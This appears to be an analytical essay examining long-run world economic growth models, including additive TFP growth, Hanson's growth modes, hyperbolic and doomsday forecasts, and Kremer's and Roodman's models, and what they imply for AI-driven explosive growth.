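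Official figures at market exchange rates show a similar pattern, with lower growth rates. According to Statistics Times, world output at constant prices rose 8.39-fold between 1960 and 2023, doubling every 20.5 years on average. The fastest growth in a single year was 6.56%, in 1964. In June the World Bank (2026) forecast growth of 2.8% for 2027, 0.4 percentage points below the average for the 2010s. That average was therefore 3.2%, which doubles output in 22 years, compared with 28 years at the pace expected for the 2020s.

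The World Bank expects world growth to fall from 2.9% in 2025 to 2.5% in 2026 because war in the Middle East has disrupted energy supplies. In its worst scenario, growth falls to 1.3%, which would mean a doubling time of 54 years if it lasted, though nobody expects it to. But the slowdown began before the war. A year earlier, the bank had already called the 2020s the weakest decade for growth since the 1960s, and it repeated that judgement this June. World output can keep doubling while some countries don't grow at all, and Fortune (2026) reports that, on the bank's figures, a quarter of developing economies will end 2026 poorer than they were before the pandemic.

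AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses De Long's figures without the adjustment for new goods. It finds that world growth fell well behind its long-run trend during the twentieth century, and that growth slowed in the last fifty years. Those who expect growth to speed up again have to explain why the recent slowdown is an exception.

### Does modern growth compound at all?

A doubling time describes an economy well only if growth is roughly proportional to size. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) argue in *Is Growth Additive?* that productivity doesn't grow that way. They study total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital and the usual measure of technology's contribution to growth. They find that US TFP has risen by about the same amount each year for some ninety years, rather than by the same percentage.

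If TFP is set to 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.025 a year since then. That was 2.5% growth at first. By 1987 TFP had doubled, so the same 0.025 was only 1.25%, and after 60 years it was 1%. With a level A and a constant yearly increment b, the doubling time is simply

T = A / b

If the annual increment stays constant at 0.025 times the starting level, the first doubling takes 1 / 0.025 = 40 years, the second 80 and the third 160. The usual doubling-time formula doesn't work here because it assumes that the percentage growth rate stays constant. When TFP is growing at 1% a year, for example, the formula gives a doubling time of 70 years, but the next doubling takes 100 years if the increments stay constant.

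Compounding and additive growth are hard to tell apart over short periods. Ten years of growth at 2% a year multiplies the starting level by 1.22 if it compounds continuously and by 1.20 if it is additive, a gap that ordinary fluctuations can easily hide. Jones and colleagues therefore used long records from a dataset by Antonin Bergeaud, Gilbert Cette and Rémy Lecat, which covers the United States from 1890 to 2022 and 23 countries, including the United States, from 1950 to 2022. They left out 1942 to 1946 for the United States.

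They then compared an additive model with an exponential one. Both models let the trend drift over time, so the exponential model could adjust to a slowdown. For each year, the researchers estimated the trend from the data up to that point and used each model to assign probabilities to possible values of TFP ten years later. A model scored well if it had assigned a high probability to the actual value. The researchers started with 90% confidence in the exponential model and updated that confidence slowly based on the scores, so that a few unusual years couldn't determine the result.

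Confidence in the additive model stayed near 10% until about the 1970s, then climbed to almost 100%, apart from a short dip in the 2000s. In US forecasts made ten years ahead, the exponential model's typical error was about 50% larger than the additive model's (0.40 against 0.26, with TFP in 1890 set to 1). The result held when the researchers changed the forecast horizon to five or fifteen years, re-estimated the models using only the data available at the time, and allowed for sudden breaks in the trend.

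Professional forecasts seem to agree with the additive model. Jones and colleagues converted long-range productivity forecasts from two American sources, the Survey of Professional Forecasters and the president's Council of Economic Advisers, into forecasts of TFP. Both sets fitted the additive model much better, except for the council's unusually optimistic forecasts of 2017 to 2021. Where the additive model and the survey differed, the model was closer to the outcome.

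In the 23 countries, Jones and colleagues report that ten-year forecast errors are 30 to 60% larger for the exponential model. In their own country table, however, the additive model's error in the median country is 0.56 times the exponential model's, which makes the exponential error almost 80% larger. The 30 to 60% range fits the table better as a measure of how much smaller the additive model's errors are. The additive model wins in every country in the table except Greece, though they name Ireland as the exception in the text. Neither mistake changes the conclusion that the additive model forecasts better. TFP also rose in nearly a straight line in Taiwan and South Korea during their decades of rapid growth. China is ambiguous because its TFP stagnated until about 1980 and then began to rise quickly.

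The researchers call additive growth a useful approximation, and say they couldn't rule out a model that curves upward more gently than the exponential one. Data up to 1960 don't favour either model, mainly because US TFP began rising much faster around 1930. With TFP in 1890 set to 1, the estimated increment went from about 0.02 a year before the 1930s to about 0.07 by 1950. Neither model predicted this change. For an economy with TFP at 2, the larger increment would cut the doubling time from 100 years to 29.

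Breaks in the growth trend limit what we can learn about AI from additive growth. Jones and colleagues cite earlier work by Philippon in which total factor productivity at the technological frontier grew linearly from 1650 to 1830, from 1830 to 1930, and from 1930 until now, with larger increments in each period. Over a long span, a series of steeper and steeper lines can look much like exponential growth, which may explain how US income per person grew at a steady average of 1.7% a year over two centuries. Within a period, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, until a new set of technologies speeds up growth. The model can't predict when the next break will come or how large it will be, and people who expect AI to transform the economy are predicting such a break.

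Even without another break, output per hour of work can curve upward while TFP rises in a straight line, because better technology makes it worthwhile to invest in more capital. In the standard model that Jones and colleagues use, output per hour is

λ = A × k^α

where k is capital per hour worked and α is capital's share of income. Firms add capital until the last unit only just pays for itself, which makes k^(1−α) proportional to A. Substituting this into the first equation makes output per hour proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). If α is one third, the exponent is 1.5.

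| Years since start | TFP | Output per hour | Gain over the previous 40 years | Current growth in output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | | 3.75% |
| 40 | 2 | 2.83 | 1.83 | 1.88% |
| 80 | 3 | 5.20 | 2.37 | 1.25% |
| 120 | 4 | 8.00 | 2.80 | 0.94% |

Each 40-year period adds more output per hour than the one before, so the graph bends upward, but the percentage growth rate falls. The first doubling of output per hour takes 23 years, the second 37 and the third 59. In an economy like this, anyone who extrapolated from the latest doubling time would forecast too much growth, even though incomes would rise by a larger amount in every generation.

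## Has growth moved through eras, each far faster than the last?

Robin Hanson thinks it has. In a paper first written in 1998 and revised in 2000, he divides history into growth modes, eras in which world output doubled at a roughly constant rate. Output grew more than a hundred times faster in the farming era than in the hunting era, and more than a hundred times faster in the industrial era than in the farming era. Another jump of that size would make output double in weeks. According to Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Hanson was the first to study output, rather than population, over such a long period.

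### How the model works

The May 2000 version uses 54 estimates of world output over two million years. Most come from De Long's preferred series, but Hanson substituted newer prehistoric figures, which start with about 10,000 people two million years ago.

The simpler of Hanson's two models adds together several quantities, each growing exponentially at its own rate. Suppose a new sector that doubles every 15 years makes up 1% of an economy, and the other 99% doubles every 900 years. Total output at first grows by 0.12% a year. After fifty years, the new sector is 9% of the economy and total growth is 0.5% a year. After a century, it is nearly half the economy and total growth is 2.3% a year. Total growth speeds up because the faster sector's share of the economy rises, even though each sector's own growth rate stays constant.

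Hanson needed four such quantities to fit the data well, and found one of them hard to interpret. It doubles every 58 years and seems to be there only to make the change from farming to industry gradual enough. The preferred model drops it and combines the modes with a different formula:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode, y is the new one and a measures how easily one replaces the other. If a is 1, the modes simply add. If it is higher, they are substitutes and the switch is sharper. If it is lower, they are complements and the switch is more gradual. In the best fit, a is 2.4 for farming and 0.094 for industry. Hanson finds this plausible because farming competed with hunting for land and labour, while better farming freed workers for industry and industry improved farming.

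| Mode | Doubling time, four exponentials | Largest mode from | Doubling time, preferred model | Largest mode from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | | |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson reports an average error of 1.8% for the four exponentials and 1.7% for the preferred model. The best-fitting hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate rises with its level, has an error of 10% and reaches infinity in 2004. Both of Hanson's models should fit better than a hyperbola because they have eight adjustable numbers and it has at most three. The percentages also look too small to be typical errors in output. For example, between the years 1 and 1000, De Long's series grows 1.9-fold and the four-exponential curve grows 2.2-fold.

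Even in the preferred model, output in 2020 doubles every 12.5 years, not every 6.3. The growth rate is a weighted average of the old and new rates, and with a = 0.094 the weights shift very slowly. The weight on industry rises from 10% in about 1806 to 50% in 2020 and 90% in about 2234, so the doubling time doesn't fall to seven years until the 2230s.

### How fast the next era would be

Hanson estimates the speed of a new mode by assuming that the next jump will resemble an earlier one. The preferred model has only two earlier jumps, so he adds a third from biology, where the largest animal brains doubled about every 34 million years before human hunters appeared. The table applies each past jump to the current mode and converts the result to annual growth.

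| Model | Past jump repeated | Next doubling time | Growth factor over one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Hunting to farming (246 times faster) | 1.3 weeks | 1.2 trillion |
| Preferred | Brains to hunting (152 times) | 2.1 weeks | 30 million |
| Preferred | Farming to industry (144 times) | 2.3 weeks | 6.8 million |
| Four exponentials | Hunting to farming (267 times) | 0.05 years | 1 million |
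| Four exponentials | Brains to hunting (148 times) | 0.1 years | 1,024 |
| Four exponentials | Farming to the 58-year mode (15 times) | 1 year | 2 |
| Four exponentials | The 58-year mode to industry (3.9 times) | 4 years | 1.19 |

Hanson calls the preferred model's range "remarkably precise". Its doubling times of 1.3 and 2.3 weeks are close, but they imply yearly growth factors that differ 180,000-fold. Rounding also matters at these speeds. The fourth row's doubling time is closer to 0.056 years, which would cut its growth factor from a million to about 230,000.

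The difference between the two models matters much more, because they fit the same data about equally well, yet one implies annual growth of at least several million-fold and the other allows annual growth of only 19%. Past jumps in the growth rate are similar in size only if the slow change from farming to industry counts as one jump. If it was two smaller jumps, by factors of 4 and 15, then past jumps range from 4 to 250 times, and the size of the next one is hard to predict from them.

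### The 2008 article

Hanson presented the argument to a wider audience in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He gives doubling times of about a quarter of a million years for hunting, 900 years for farming and 15 years for industry, so growth sped up about 250-fold and then about 60-fold. He writes that a similar jump would make the economy double in "somewhere from a week to a month".

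That doesn't follow from a 15-year doubling time. Dividing 15 years by 250 gives three weeks, and dividing it by 60 gives three months. Dividing 6.3 years by the same numbers gives 1.3 to 5.5 weeks, which is close to the published range. The article seems to calculate the 60-fold jump from the observed doubling time and then apply it to the much shorter doubling time in the preferred model. Using 6.3 years throughout would make the jump to industry 144-fold and give the original 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Using 15 years throughout gives three weeks to three months, or yearly growth of between 16-fold and 100,000-fold.

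The article's date for the next transition has the same problem. It counts nine doublings of output under hunting, seven under farming and ten so far under industry, which would make a transition "already overdue". Brain size doubled 16 times, and IEEE Spectrum says the transition would come around 2075 if industrial output did the same. At 15 years each, the six remaining doublings would take until 2098. Completing them by 2075 requires a doubling every 11 years, which is what the preferred model implies for that period.

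The article also explains what might cause such a jump. Improving one small sector wouldn't be enough, since even a revolution in manufacturing would affect less than a tenth of the US economy. But wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so machines that could replace most human labour would affect nearly everything. Hanson thought the most likely route was to scan human brains and simulate them on computers. These simulated workers would be quicker to produce than people and would get cheaper as computing did. This argument supports faster growth, but not a doubling time of weeks. The main version of Hanson's own model of machine intelligence gives a doubling time of 18 months.

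At the start of the published article, Hanson expects a change "more dramatic" than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He later called this a bit too bold, and said the last draft had described a change that "may" come and would be just as dramatic as those two.

### When the next era would begin

Hanson dates the next transition by assuming that the industrial era will bring as much growth as an earlier era did. In a variant, he counts the new mode's doublings only after it becomes the largest part of the economy.

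| Model and assumption | If industry matches an earlier era of output | If industry matches brain growth |
|---|---|---|
| Four exponentials, same growth in total output | 1963, 2032 or 2066 | 2162 |
| Preferred model, same growth in total output | 1976 or 1996 | 2072 |
| Preferred model, same number of doublings once largest | 2067 or 2075 | 2120 |

Three of these ten dates had passed before Hanson published the list. The last row also depends on industry becoming the largest mode in 2020 and then doubling every 6.3 years.

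Hanson tested the models by refitting them to data only up to 1900 and predicting growth over the next century. The four exponentials predicted a 35-fold rise in output (a doubling time of 19.5 years), and the preferred model predicted a 22-fold rise (22.4 years). Output actually rose 37-fold (19.2 years). The preferred model did worse mainly because it predicted that industry would become the largest mode in about 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of industry's doubling time hardly changed, at 6.4 years, so Hanson concluded that the model is better at estimating growth rates than dates.

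By 1900, though, industrialisation was well under way, so this was a test of forecasting growth within an era. A harder test is whether the same method would have predicted industry from the earlier eras. In the preferred model, output doubled 8.9 times during the hunting era. If farming had lasted for as many doublings, industry would have taken over in about the year 3200. The method does better on speed. If growth had sped up after farming by the same factors as in the earlier jumps, 152 and 246, output would have doubled every 3.7 to 6 years under industry, close to the model's 6.3. But the world economy has never doubled that fast, even in the 1960s boom.

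### Has the world been heading towards a 6.3-year doubling?

Hanson explains the gap between 6.3 and 15 years by saying the world is in the middle of a long, slow transition. If so, growth should have kept speeding up after 2000. Hanson's preferred model implies that output would grow 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, and the four-exponential model implies about 2.4-fold. In Roodman's series, output doubled. Hanson's data also include De Long's adjustment for new goods. If that adjustment continued at its average pace, it would raise actual growth to about 2.3-fold, which is close to the four-exponential forecast and well short of the preferred model's. The four-exponential model therefore did better both in Hanson's test and in the two decades after publication, but it puts the next doubling time anywhere between weeks and years.

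The transition may also look slow because the world total combines countries that industrialised at different times, Britain long before China. Even if each country switched abruptly to faster growth, the total would speed up gradually as more countries switched and the early ones came to make up more of it. The low value of a for industry might then reflect how slowly industrialisation spread rather than how well farming and industry complemented each other, and the 6.3-year doubling time might come from fitting the wrong formula to that spread. In the comments on his essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, Ben Garfinkel argues that nobody should expect the global change to look like a sum of two exponentials. He adds that population figures for 1500 to 1800 are too uncertain to show the exact shape of the change, and that crops brought from the Americas, such as potatoes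 and maize, probably caused much of the growth at the time.

Farming may have spread unevenly too. Roodman, commenting on the essay, singles out the radiocarbon evidence that it brought separate accelerations in different regions.

### Are the eras real?

Garfinkel nevertheless finds distinct eras plausible, because their sources of growth seem so different. Nomadic hunters couldn't build up much capital, and farming societies depended on plants and animals for most of their energy. Modern economies have fossil fuels, mass education and organised research. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replies in the same discussion that a long list of differences makes a sudden jump harder to explain, since they would all have to change together. He accepts the argument for farming, where food people grew could overtake food they found. Garfinkel answers that the later changes did happen within a few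 centuries of one another, even if nobody has a satisfying explanation.

Christiano also objects to judging the three-mode model by its best fit alone. Even if history quite likely had a few eras, any particular set of dates and growth rates is much less likely, and a fair comparison with a simpler model has to allow for this. Roodman adds that Hanson never specified how random errors arise, so there is no rigorous way to say how much better one fit is than another. This matters because Hanson's largest errors come in waves lasting 500 to 1,500 years. Neighbouring data points can deviate from the model for the same reason, so the 54 points provide less evidence than 54 independent ones would.

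Hanson also looks to archaeology for support in *Testing My Growth Model*. He argues that the change from hunting to farming should have been about as smooth as the industrial revolution, with growth rising from around 100,000 years ago until farming was near full speed 5,000 years ago. He cites evidence that people made stone-tipped spears much earlier than archaeologists had thought, and that a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan resembled much later ones. These finds count against a sudden revolution in behaviour 50,000 years ago, but they don't measure growth, and they would fit continuous acceleration equally well. They also fit poorly with the preferred model, in which the switch to farming is sharp and farming adds less to growth than hunting does until about 7900 BCE.

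A more basic complaint is that nobody knows when this kind of extrapolation is valid. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* gives the example of a huge nuclear bomb dropped on New York. We couldn't use past economic eras to judge whether it could cause human extinction, so we need to understand the causes of an event before deciding whether the trend applies. In the comments, someone who is evidently Hanson objects that the critic offers no other basis for estimating rates. That is a fair defence of using history when there is nothing better, but two or three past jumps are still a small sample, and Hanson himself notes that brain growth, which is needed for the third, isn't obviously growth in output.

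### How the forecast has changed

In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), Hanson expected that a new growth mode might arrive within about 50 years and double output every one month to four years. In the May 2000 paper, he wrote that a dramatic change was likely within a century, with a doubling time perhaps as short as two weeks. In the October version, he replaced "will likely" with "could" in the conclusions, which Holden Karnofsky quotes in *A note on historical economic growth*, and gave a doubling time of "roughly two weeks or less". He wrote in the abstract of that version that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days rather than years.

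Hanson's 2023 forecast in *AI Risk Again* is slower and less definite about timing. If past trends continue, he writes, the world will probably enter a transition within the next few centuries. This would last about a decade and leave output doubling "every few months or faster", most likely because of AI. Hanson still gives the present doubling time as 15 years, which a 60-fold speedup would shorten to three months. Starting from 20 years, which is closer to the recent record, speedups of 60 to 250 times would give a doubling time between four weeks and four months.

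### What happens after the next jump

The same essay suggests that a still faster mode might follow within a year or two. Roodman points out that a chain of such jumps ends in a singularity, with output becoming infinite at a finite date, even though growth within each era is only exponential. If each era lasts N doublings and each is J times faster than the last, all the eras from one with doubling time T onwards take

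N × T × J / (J − 1)

If each era lasts eight doublings and grows 150 times faster than the last, a first era with a two-week doubling time lasts 16 weeks. In the next era, output doubles every 2.2 hours and the era lasts 18 hours. In the one after that, output doubles every 54 seconds. An infinite series of such eras would take 16.1 weeks in total.

Hanson doesn't expect this to happen, because growth would run into physical limits. He argues that a mode with a two-year doubling time would last only forty years even if it went through twenty doublings, more than he counts for any earlier mode. Karnofsky therefore thinks explosive growth this century would remain plausible if history consisted of separate eras rather than one long acceleration, though the case for it would be somewhat weaker. He sees no strong reason for the eras to follow a regular pattern, but treats Hanson's extrapolation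 as a reasonable best guess at what would happen if they did.

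## Has growth been speeding up all along?

Growth is far faster now than it was ten thousand years ago, but nobody knows whether it rose continuously or in a few bursts. Hanson's growth modes are one version of the burst view. The main version of the continuous view is hyperbolic growth, in which a bigger economy always grows faster, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. A hyperbola fits the long record well for such a simple curve, but it also reaches infinity on a definite date. The most famous such date, 13 November 2026, has just passed.

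### How infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time

In a hyperbolic model the growth rate is proportional to output raised to a power B:

growth rate = s × Y^B

Here Y is output and s is a constant. If B is zero, the growth rate never changes and growth is exponential. If B is above zero, a doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^B, so the next doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long. With B = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes 20 years, the next ones take 10, 5 and 2.5, and all of them together take 40 years, however many there are. When the first doubling takes T years, the total is

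T + T × 2^(−B) + T × 2^(−2B) + … = T / (1 − 2^(−B))

This is finite for any B above zero, and a smaller B only postpones the end. If the first doubling takes 20 years, the whole series takes 63 years when B is 0.55 and 299 years when B is 0.1. The same equation gives the time left at any moment as 1 / (B × k), where k is the current continuous growth rate.

Growth can also keep speeding up without output becoming infinite in a finite time. Roodman describes a model by the demographer Ronald Lee in which the growth rate rises with the logarithm of output instead of a power of it. Doublings then take roughly T, T/2, T/3, T/4 and so on, and that series has no finite sum. If T is 20 years, the first hundred doublings would take about a century, so the difference between the two kinds of model matters less in practice than in mathematics.

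### The forecast for 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They were in the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois. Most animals compete harder as they become more crowded, which slows their growth. The three engineers reasoned that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might protect itself better against nature and grow faster. Their best fit was

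population = 179 billion / τ^0.99

where τ is the number of years left until late 2026, give or take 5.5 years. This makes B very slightly more than 1, so each doubling should use up half of the time remaining. (The paper prints 0.445 instead of one half, but its own formula gives 0.503.) The typical error was 7%. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years, and Charlemagne to within 300. Run backwards, the formula puts the first human being 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

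The table compares the formula with what happened.

| Year | Population by the formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Growth a year over the next decade, formula | Growth a year over the next decade, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 4.6% | 1.2% |
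| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 | | |

For more than thirty years, population was above the level the formula predicted. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* reports that this was still true in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. But population growth had peaked at 2.1% in 1968, and during the 1970s it dropped below the rate the formula required. Because of the earlier surplus, population stayed above the predicted level for about another twenty years. The growth rate therefore shows sooner than the level whether a hyperbolic trend is still holding.

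When the day came, there were a little over 8 billion people, and the population was growing by less than 1% a year. The engineers probably never expected otherwise, and their choice of a Friday the 13th suggests they were joking. But they seriously proposed cutting the average number of children per family to just over two. Women had about five children each in the early 1950s and about two and a half by the late 2010s.

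### More people, more ideas, more people

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied an economic mechanism for the engineers' curve, which had come with only a rough intuition about cooperation. An idea takes the same effort to invent however many people use it. If each person is equally likely to invent something, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. Before industrialization, better technology mostly allowed more people to survive at the same low income, and those extra people then had more ideas.

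In the simplest version, output is

Y = A × p^α × land^(1−α)

where A is technology, p is population and α is labour's share of output. Land is fixed. If population always adjusts until income is back at subsistence, then p is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). With α at two-thirds, technology that is 1% better supports 3% more people. Kremer then assumes that technology's growth rate is g × p, where g is inventiveness per person. Population growth must therefore be g × p / (1 − α), which is proportional to population. That is hyperbolic growth with B = 1.

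Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. The estimated exponent was 1.03 (standard error 0.08) for the whole record and 1.22 for the record up to 1960. Weighting every period equally, whatever its length, gave 1.43 and 0.91. AI Impacts, using De Long's data, also found that growth rates rose roughly in line with the size of the economy.

A second test compares technology across isolated regions, so it doesn't depend on ancient growth rates. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If more people means more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further by the time Europeans arrived, and they had. The Old World was ahead of the Americas, which had cities and elaborate calendars. Australia came next, followed by Tasmania, which lacked even boomerangs and bone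 needles. The people of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer puts the probability of getting this order by chance at 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

Those odds assume that every ordering would be equally likely without Kremer's mechanism. But a larger landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same order even if the number of inventors made no difference. The model also fits the ranking better than the actual densities. When Kremer tunes it to match the Old World's population density in 1500, it predicts a density in the Americas about a sixth of the estimate, and it requires inventiveness per person to be about six times what the first test implies. The islands are good evidence that isolation and small numbers hold technology back, but weak evidence for any particular value of B.

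### Roodman's model and its near-certain explosion

Kremer treated the error in each period as independent, but a plague or a lucky invention also affects growth in later periods. Roodman built a model in which random shocks arrive continuously and feed into later growth. It has four parameters: the strength of reinvestment, the exponent B, a constant rate of depreciation, and the size of the shocks. Simulated histories that begin in 10,000 BCE vary widely. In a set of twenty that Coefficient Giving published, one takes off by 3000 BCE and some still haven't by 5000 CE.

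Roodman fitted the model to gross world product (GWP) instead of population, using data from 10,000 BCE to 2019. His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In simulations starting from 2019 output, the median year in which output reaches infinity is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Under the fitted model, the chance that output never explodes is about 10^−69.

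That last number is the share of simulated histories that avoid an explosion if the equation is exactly right and stays right forever. It doesn't measure how likely the world is to avoid one. The equation includes no resource limits and no separate population that might stop growing. Suppose someone is 90% sure of the model and thinks that, if it is wrong, an explosion is as likely as not. Their estimated chance of no explosion is then 5%, and almost all of it comes from doubt about the model. Taken literally, the forecast is also impossible, because output can't be infinite.

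The probabilities also depend heavily on the choice of data. When Roodman starts the record a million years ago and uses yearly figures after 1950, the fitted model gives humanity's early economy a 98% chance of never taking off. In the preferred version, which starts in 10,000 BCE, that chance is about one in six billion.

The model also fails some of its own tests. If it were correct, actual output would fall above and below its median prediction at random. Instead, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of what the model predicted from earlier data, and output since 1990 has been persistently lower than predicted. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, which gives some support to the view that growth has come in distinct eras.

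Roodman reads the infinite output in his model as a sign of instability rather than a forecast. He thinks a system in which growth feeds on itself could shoot far upwards or collapse, and is unlikely to keep growing at one steady rate. In one variant of the model, for example, economic activity uses up a natural resource that renews slowly. Output starts to explode, then falls to zero as the resource runs down.

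### Why the series ends in 2060 and the model in 2047

World output doubled in the 19 years from 2000 to 2019. If B is 0.55, each later doubling takes 0.683 times as long as the one before (2^(−0.55) = 0.683).

| Doubling | Years it takes | Ends in |
|---|---|---|
| First | 19.0 | 2019 |
| Second | 13.0 | 2032 |
| Third | 8.9 | 2041 |
| Fourth | 6.1 | 2047 |
| Fifth | 4.1 | 2051 |
| Sixth | 2.8 | 2054 |
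| Seventh | 1.9 | 2056 |
| Eighth | 1.3 | 2057 |
| All the rest | 2.8 | 2060 |

The doubling times add up to 19 / (1 − 0.683), or about 60 years, so the series that starts in 2000 ends in 2060. Growth would pass 30% a year in about 2053. If B is two standard errors lower or higher, at 0.45 or 0.65, the series ends in 2071 or 2052 instead.

This calculation uses the same B as Roodman's model but ends 13 years later because it starts from the economy's actual growth rate. In the model, growth depends only on the level of output and on chance. Given the level of output in 2019, the whole historical pattern implies much faster growth than the economy had. A smooth hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2047 would need growth of about 6.7% in 2019, but actual growth averaged 3.6% in the 2010s. The model treats the shortfall as bad luck and assumes that growth returns to the old pattern at once, while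 the series carries part of the shortfall forward.

Even the series overstates recent growth. It assumes that growth reached 4.5% by 2019, because it has growth speeding up during each doubling as well as between them. With the 3.6% growth of the 2010s instead, the formula 1 / (B × k) gives 51 years from the middle of that decade, or about 2066. With the 2.5% that the World Bank expects for the 2020s, it gives 74 years, which is close to the end of the century.

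Under true hyperbolic growth, the predicted date of the explosion should stay the same as new data arrive, but it has been moving later. When Roodman used data only up to 2000, the median date was 2031. Adding data through 2019 moved it to 2047. With De Long's figures up to 2000, the median was 2022. Roodman also gets a median of 2060 from the million-year record with yearly figures after 1950, which matches the series above only by coincidence. The same record with one figure per decade after 1950 gives 2041.

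### Did growth speed up before industry?

Everyone in this debate agrees that growth sped up enormously around the industrial revolution. If growth had already been speeding up for thousands of years, the industrial revolution looks like part of a long trend that might resume. Otherwise, it may have been a single change that is now over.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, Garfinkel found very little evidence that growth accelerated continuously before industrialization. He tested what he calls the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis, that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. His first objection is that, as far as he can tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in a much older book.

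Christiano defends continuous acceleration, but he concedes that the apparent speed-up after the year 1 depends on the population estimate for that year, and that an error of 50% could remove it. Kremer's figures are 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 545 million in 1600. If the middle figure were higher, growth would have been faster before the year 1 and slower after it.

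| Population in the year 1 | Doubling time before | Doubling time from then to 1600 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million (Kremer) | 1,850 years | 950 years |
| 255 million | 1,670 years | 1,460 years |
| 340 million | 1,560 years | 2,350 years |

With the middle figure, growth barely speeds up, and with the highest, it slows down. Roodman checked whether errors in early data affect his results by raising or lowering ancient output by a factor of up to 2.7. The median explosion date moved only to 2043 or 2050. But he moved all the early figures in the same direction, with smaller changes for later dates, so the check doesn't cover an error in one crucial year.

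Garfinkel's second objection is statistical. His fit to population growth up to 1700 gives a range for B of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. Population grew about 150-fold between 10,000 BC and 1700, so at the bottom of this range the growth rate would have fallen by almost two-thirds, and at the top it would have risen twelvefold. Data this weak can neither rule out steady exponential growth nor establish it.

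Roodman replies that Garfinkel tested the wrong value of B. Rejecting B = 1 rules out Kremer's version, but any B above zero still gives accelerating growth and a singularity, and Roodman's own estimate is only 0.55. Garfinkel accepts the criticism and says he would call the record consistent with hyperbolic growth if the estimate of B for the period before 1700 weren't significantly below 0.5. His own result is borderline by that standard.

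The third objection concerns the mechanism. Garfinkel notes that more recent data on one of the model's key parameters might remove the hyperbolic growth altogether. Kremer's general model shows how this could happen. Let φ measure how existing technology affects the search for more: φ = 1 gives the simple model, and a negative φ means that each advance makes the next one harder. If total inventiveness is still proportional to population, then

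B = 1 − L × (1 − φ)

where L is land's share of output. With L at one third and φ at zero, B is 0.67. Roodman cites research by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on the United States since 1930 that implies a φ of about −2.1. This would make B slightly negative, and growth would no longer accelerate. If land's share is a tenth, however, the same φ gives a B of 0.69, and φ would have to fall to −9 before acceleration stopped. So the disagreement turns partly on how much fixed natural resources hold production back. A third is a reasonable figure for farming societies and far too high for modern ones, but then the value of φ comes from modern research and may not apply to ancient farmers.

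Garfinkel also finds it suspicious that the model explains faster growth mainly by the number of people. He suggests that, taken to an extreme, the model implies that hunter-gatherers as numerous as today's population would soon be growing faster than we are. Roodman answers that economists count institutions and culture as part of technology, and that these may also improve faster when more societies are experimenting.

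The best direct evidence may be radiocarbon data on separate regional accelerations in population growth. Researchers use the number of dated remains as a rough guide to population, and Garfinkel says they usually link each burst of growth to the start of intensive farming. Christiano doubts that counting remains works when people are changing how they live, because that also changes what they leave behind. He also suspects that researchers date the start of intensive farming by looking for the burst. Garfinkel himself thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that the data are useless for this question.

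Because the early data are so poor, the answer depends heavily on whether time is counted in years or in doublings. Christiano expects growth to speed up every few doublings, so he finds the last five hundred years much more informative than a thousand years of slow growth in antiquity. On that view, changes between 10,000 BC and 1500 are only about a sixth of the evidence. Someone who thinks accelerations are equally likely in any year would give those millennia most of the weight. Garfinkel replies that the centuries after 1500 can't settle whether growth was speeding up all along, because growth would also have sped up then in a one-off transition.

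These writers differ less in their conclusions than in their arguments. Christiano answers "maybe, maybe not" to whether history implies a takeoff soon, but he thinks history gives people reason not to assume that the future will resemble the recent past. Roodman gives significant weight to the possibility that the accelerations are over. Garfinkel says that if growth has jumped twice, a simple extrapolation gives better than even odds that it will jump again at some point. Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration. The record does seem ambiguous before 1500, because the figures are too uncertain to distinguish a smooth rise from a couple of jumps.

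### Why growth stopped speeding up, and why AI might restart it

Kremer's model includes an explanation of why the acceleration ended. Technology improves faster as population grows, but there is a limit to how fast people can have children, so technology eventually improves faster than population can grow, and incomes rise. Extra money lets more children survive when incomes are low, but at high incomes people tend to have fewer children, because their time is worth more and they spend more on educating each child. This shift to small families, called the demographic transition, breaks the loop because more output no longer leads to more people.

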